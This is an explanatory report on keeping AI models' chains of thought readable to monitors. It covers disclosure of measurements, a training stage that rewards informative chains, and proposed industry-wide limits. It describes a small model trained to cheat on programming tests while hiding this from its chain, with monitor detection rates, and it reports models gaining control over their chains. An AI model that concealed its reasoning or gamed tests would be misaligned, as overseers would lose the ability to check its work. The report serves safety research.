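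Companies have also broken the rule by accident. OpenAI graded chains during reinforcement learning, and Anthropic trained on chains of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that Anthropic's training on chains may explain why Claude models used to have far more control over their chains than OpenAI's models did. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Astra has since reached a similar level of control, and OpenAI says it put no direct pressure on Astra's chain, so a model can evidently gain such control in other ways.

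The main objection to the rule is that it guards against only one cause of decline. Astra became harder to monitor even though OpenAI says it followed the rule.

### Publishing the measurements

OpenAI began to report controllability in its system cards with GPT-5.4 Thinking, in March 2026. Others want developers to report more. The Frontier Model Forum calls for standard tests that would give each model a concrete score. Davies and Bearman want every leading developer to disclose the indicators on which they compared OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, published in December, draganover (2026) asked every leading laboratory to publish how its models' no-CoT horizons change with perplexity, as OpenAI has done. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, the EU's code of practice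 for AI developers requires them to file some reports with the AI Office, the EU's regulator.

Ward and colleagues describe their tests as cheap to run, but the commercial drawback is larger. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing perplexity gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, though he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

The objection is that reporting a decline in readability does not prevent it. OpenAI reported lower monitorability for Astra, and later weaker results in some tests for GPT-6.2 Astra, but released both models. Reporting will protect readability only if a bad result has consequences, such as a delayed release or a return to an earlier version of the model.

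### Training for informative chains

As a more active remedy, Anwar and colleagues propose an extra training stage that rewards chains of thought for being informative about what the model does next. This stage needs no labels or monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular reader.

For each question x, the model writes n pairs, each with a chain z and an output o. The method then asks how much more likely an output is after its own chain than after the chains in the group on average. The reward for pair i is

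r_i = (1/|o_i|) × [ln π(o_i | x, z_i) − ln((1/n) × Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k))]

where π is the probability the model gives to the output and |o_i| is its length in tokens. Suppose the model writes four chains, and a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is 0.35, and the reward is ln(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the answer were equally likely after all four chains, the reward would be zero, because reading the chain would tell nobody anything about the answer.

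The method caps the reward so that training concentrates on the least informative chains instead of further improving the best ones. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain, since the model could otherwise earn the reward by giving words private meanings.

When applied to the model whose chains had been shortened, the training recovered 56% of the lost grade on the science questions and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the lost grade and kept 73% of the reduction. More readable chains are therefore longer, which makes answers slower and more expensive.

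A harder test used a small model that the researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on programming tests without its chain revealing this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Programs that really worked | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| False alarms on honest programs | 2.9% | 3.9% |

The share of all programs that cheated unnoticed, found by multiplying the rates, fell from about 85% to 17%. Most of that improvement came from the model cheating less. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating. Without the penalty on changed meanings, the monitor caught more of the cheating (54.5%) but raised false alarms on a fifth of the honest programs.

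The main objection is that this training optimises the chain, which the hands-off rule exists to prevent. Anwar and colleagues concede that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to write informative-looking chains while keeping the ability to conceal things. In one experiment, they found no meaningful increase in the model's control over its chain, which is encouraging. The training also helped models whose chains the researchers had not damaged first, and made it easier for monitors to predict unsafe responses. But these experiments don't show whether the method would restore what a model like Astra has lost.

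### Limits that companies share

A company that keeps its models readable may fall behind one that does not. Pachocki warned in September against a race that would leave models unmonitorable, and *Astra is hard to monitor* warns that such a race could start merely because competitors believe OpenAI has begun it. Several people have therefore proposed limits that would bind all the leading companies.

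Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had pushed for such commitments inside OpenAI. The company dismissed all three around the start of October, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. They dispute this, and Korbak believes his warnings about monitoring were the real reason. In an open letter, the three argued that companies should not go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability as long as they rely on it for safety, Understanding AI reports.

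A company that limits looping loses the efficiency that made the technique attractive, so it must either pay to run a larger network or accept a weaker model.

A limit is also hard to define. A ban on looping would still allow a company to build an ordinary network with twice as many layers, which would move just as much reasoning out of the text. A cap on the number of layers a token passes through, counting repeats, would be harder to get around, and Pachocki used a similar measure to defend Astra. To check it, outsiders would need to see each model's design, which companies guard closely. The cap also would not limit better pretraining, which lets a network of the same depth do more before it writes.

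Perplexity could be used to set a limit on that. Pachocki has proposed it as a common metric for safety standards, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he hopes the field can agree to "common limits". But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that perplexity measures only pretraining, and the figures depend on how each company divides text into tokens and on the data it uses. A cap on perplexity would also restrain AI progress in general, so it is a much larger request than a ban on one opaque design.

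Any limit would have to cover models that companies have not released. In late November, TRT Haber's *Anthropic ve OpenAI, henüz yayımlamadıkları çok daha gelişmiş yapay zeka sistemlerine sahip* relayed an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic had more advanced systems in-house, and that these systems showed less of their reasoning. The report, which relies on unnamed sources, also said that people in the companies and the research community had discussed keeping the most advanced future models for internal use only. Outsiders would find it hardest to check whether those models complied with a limit.
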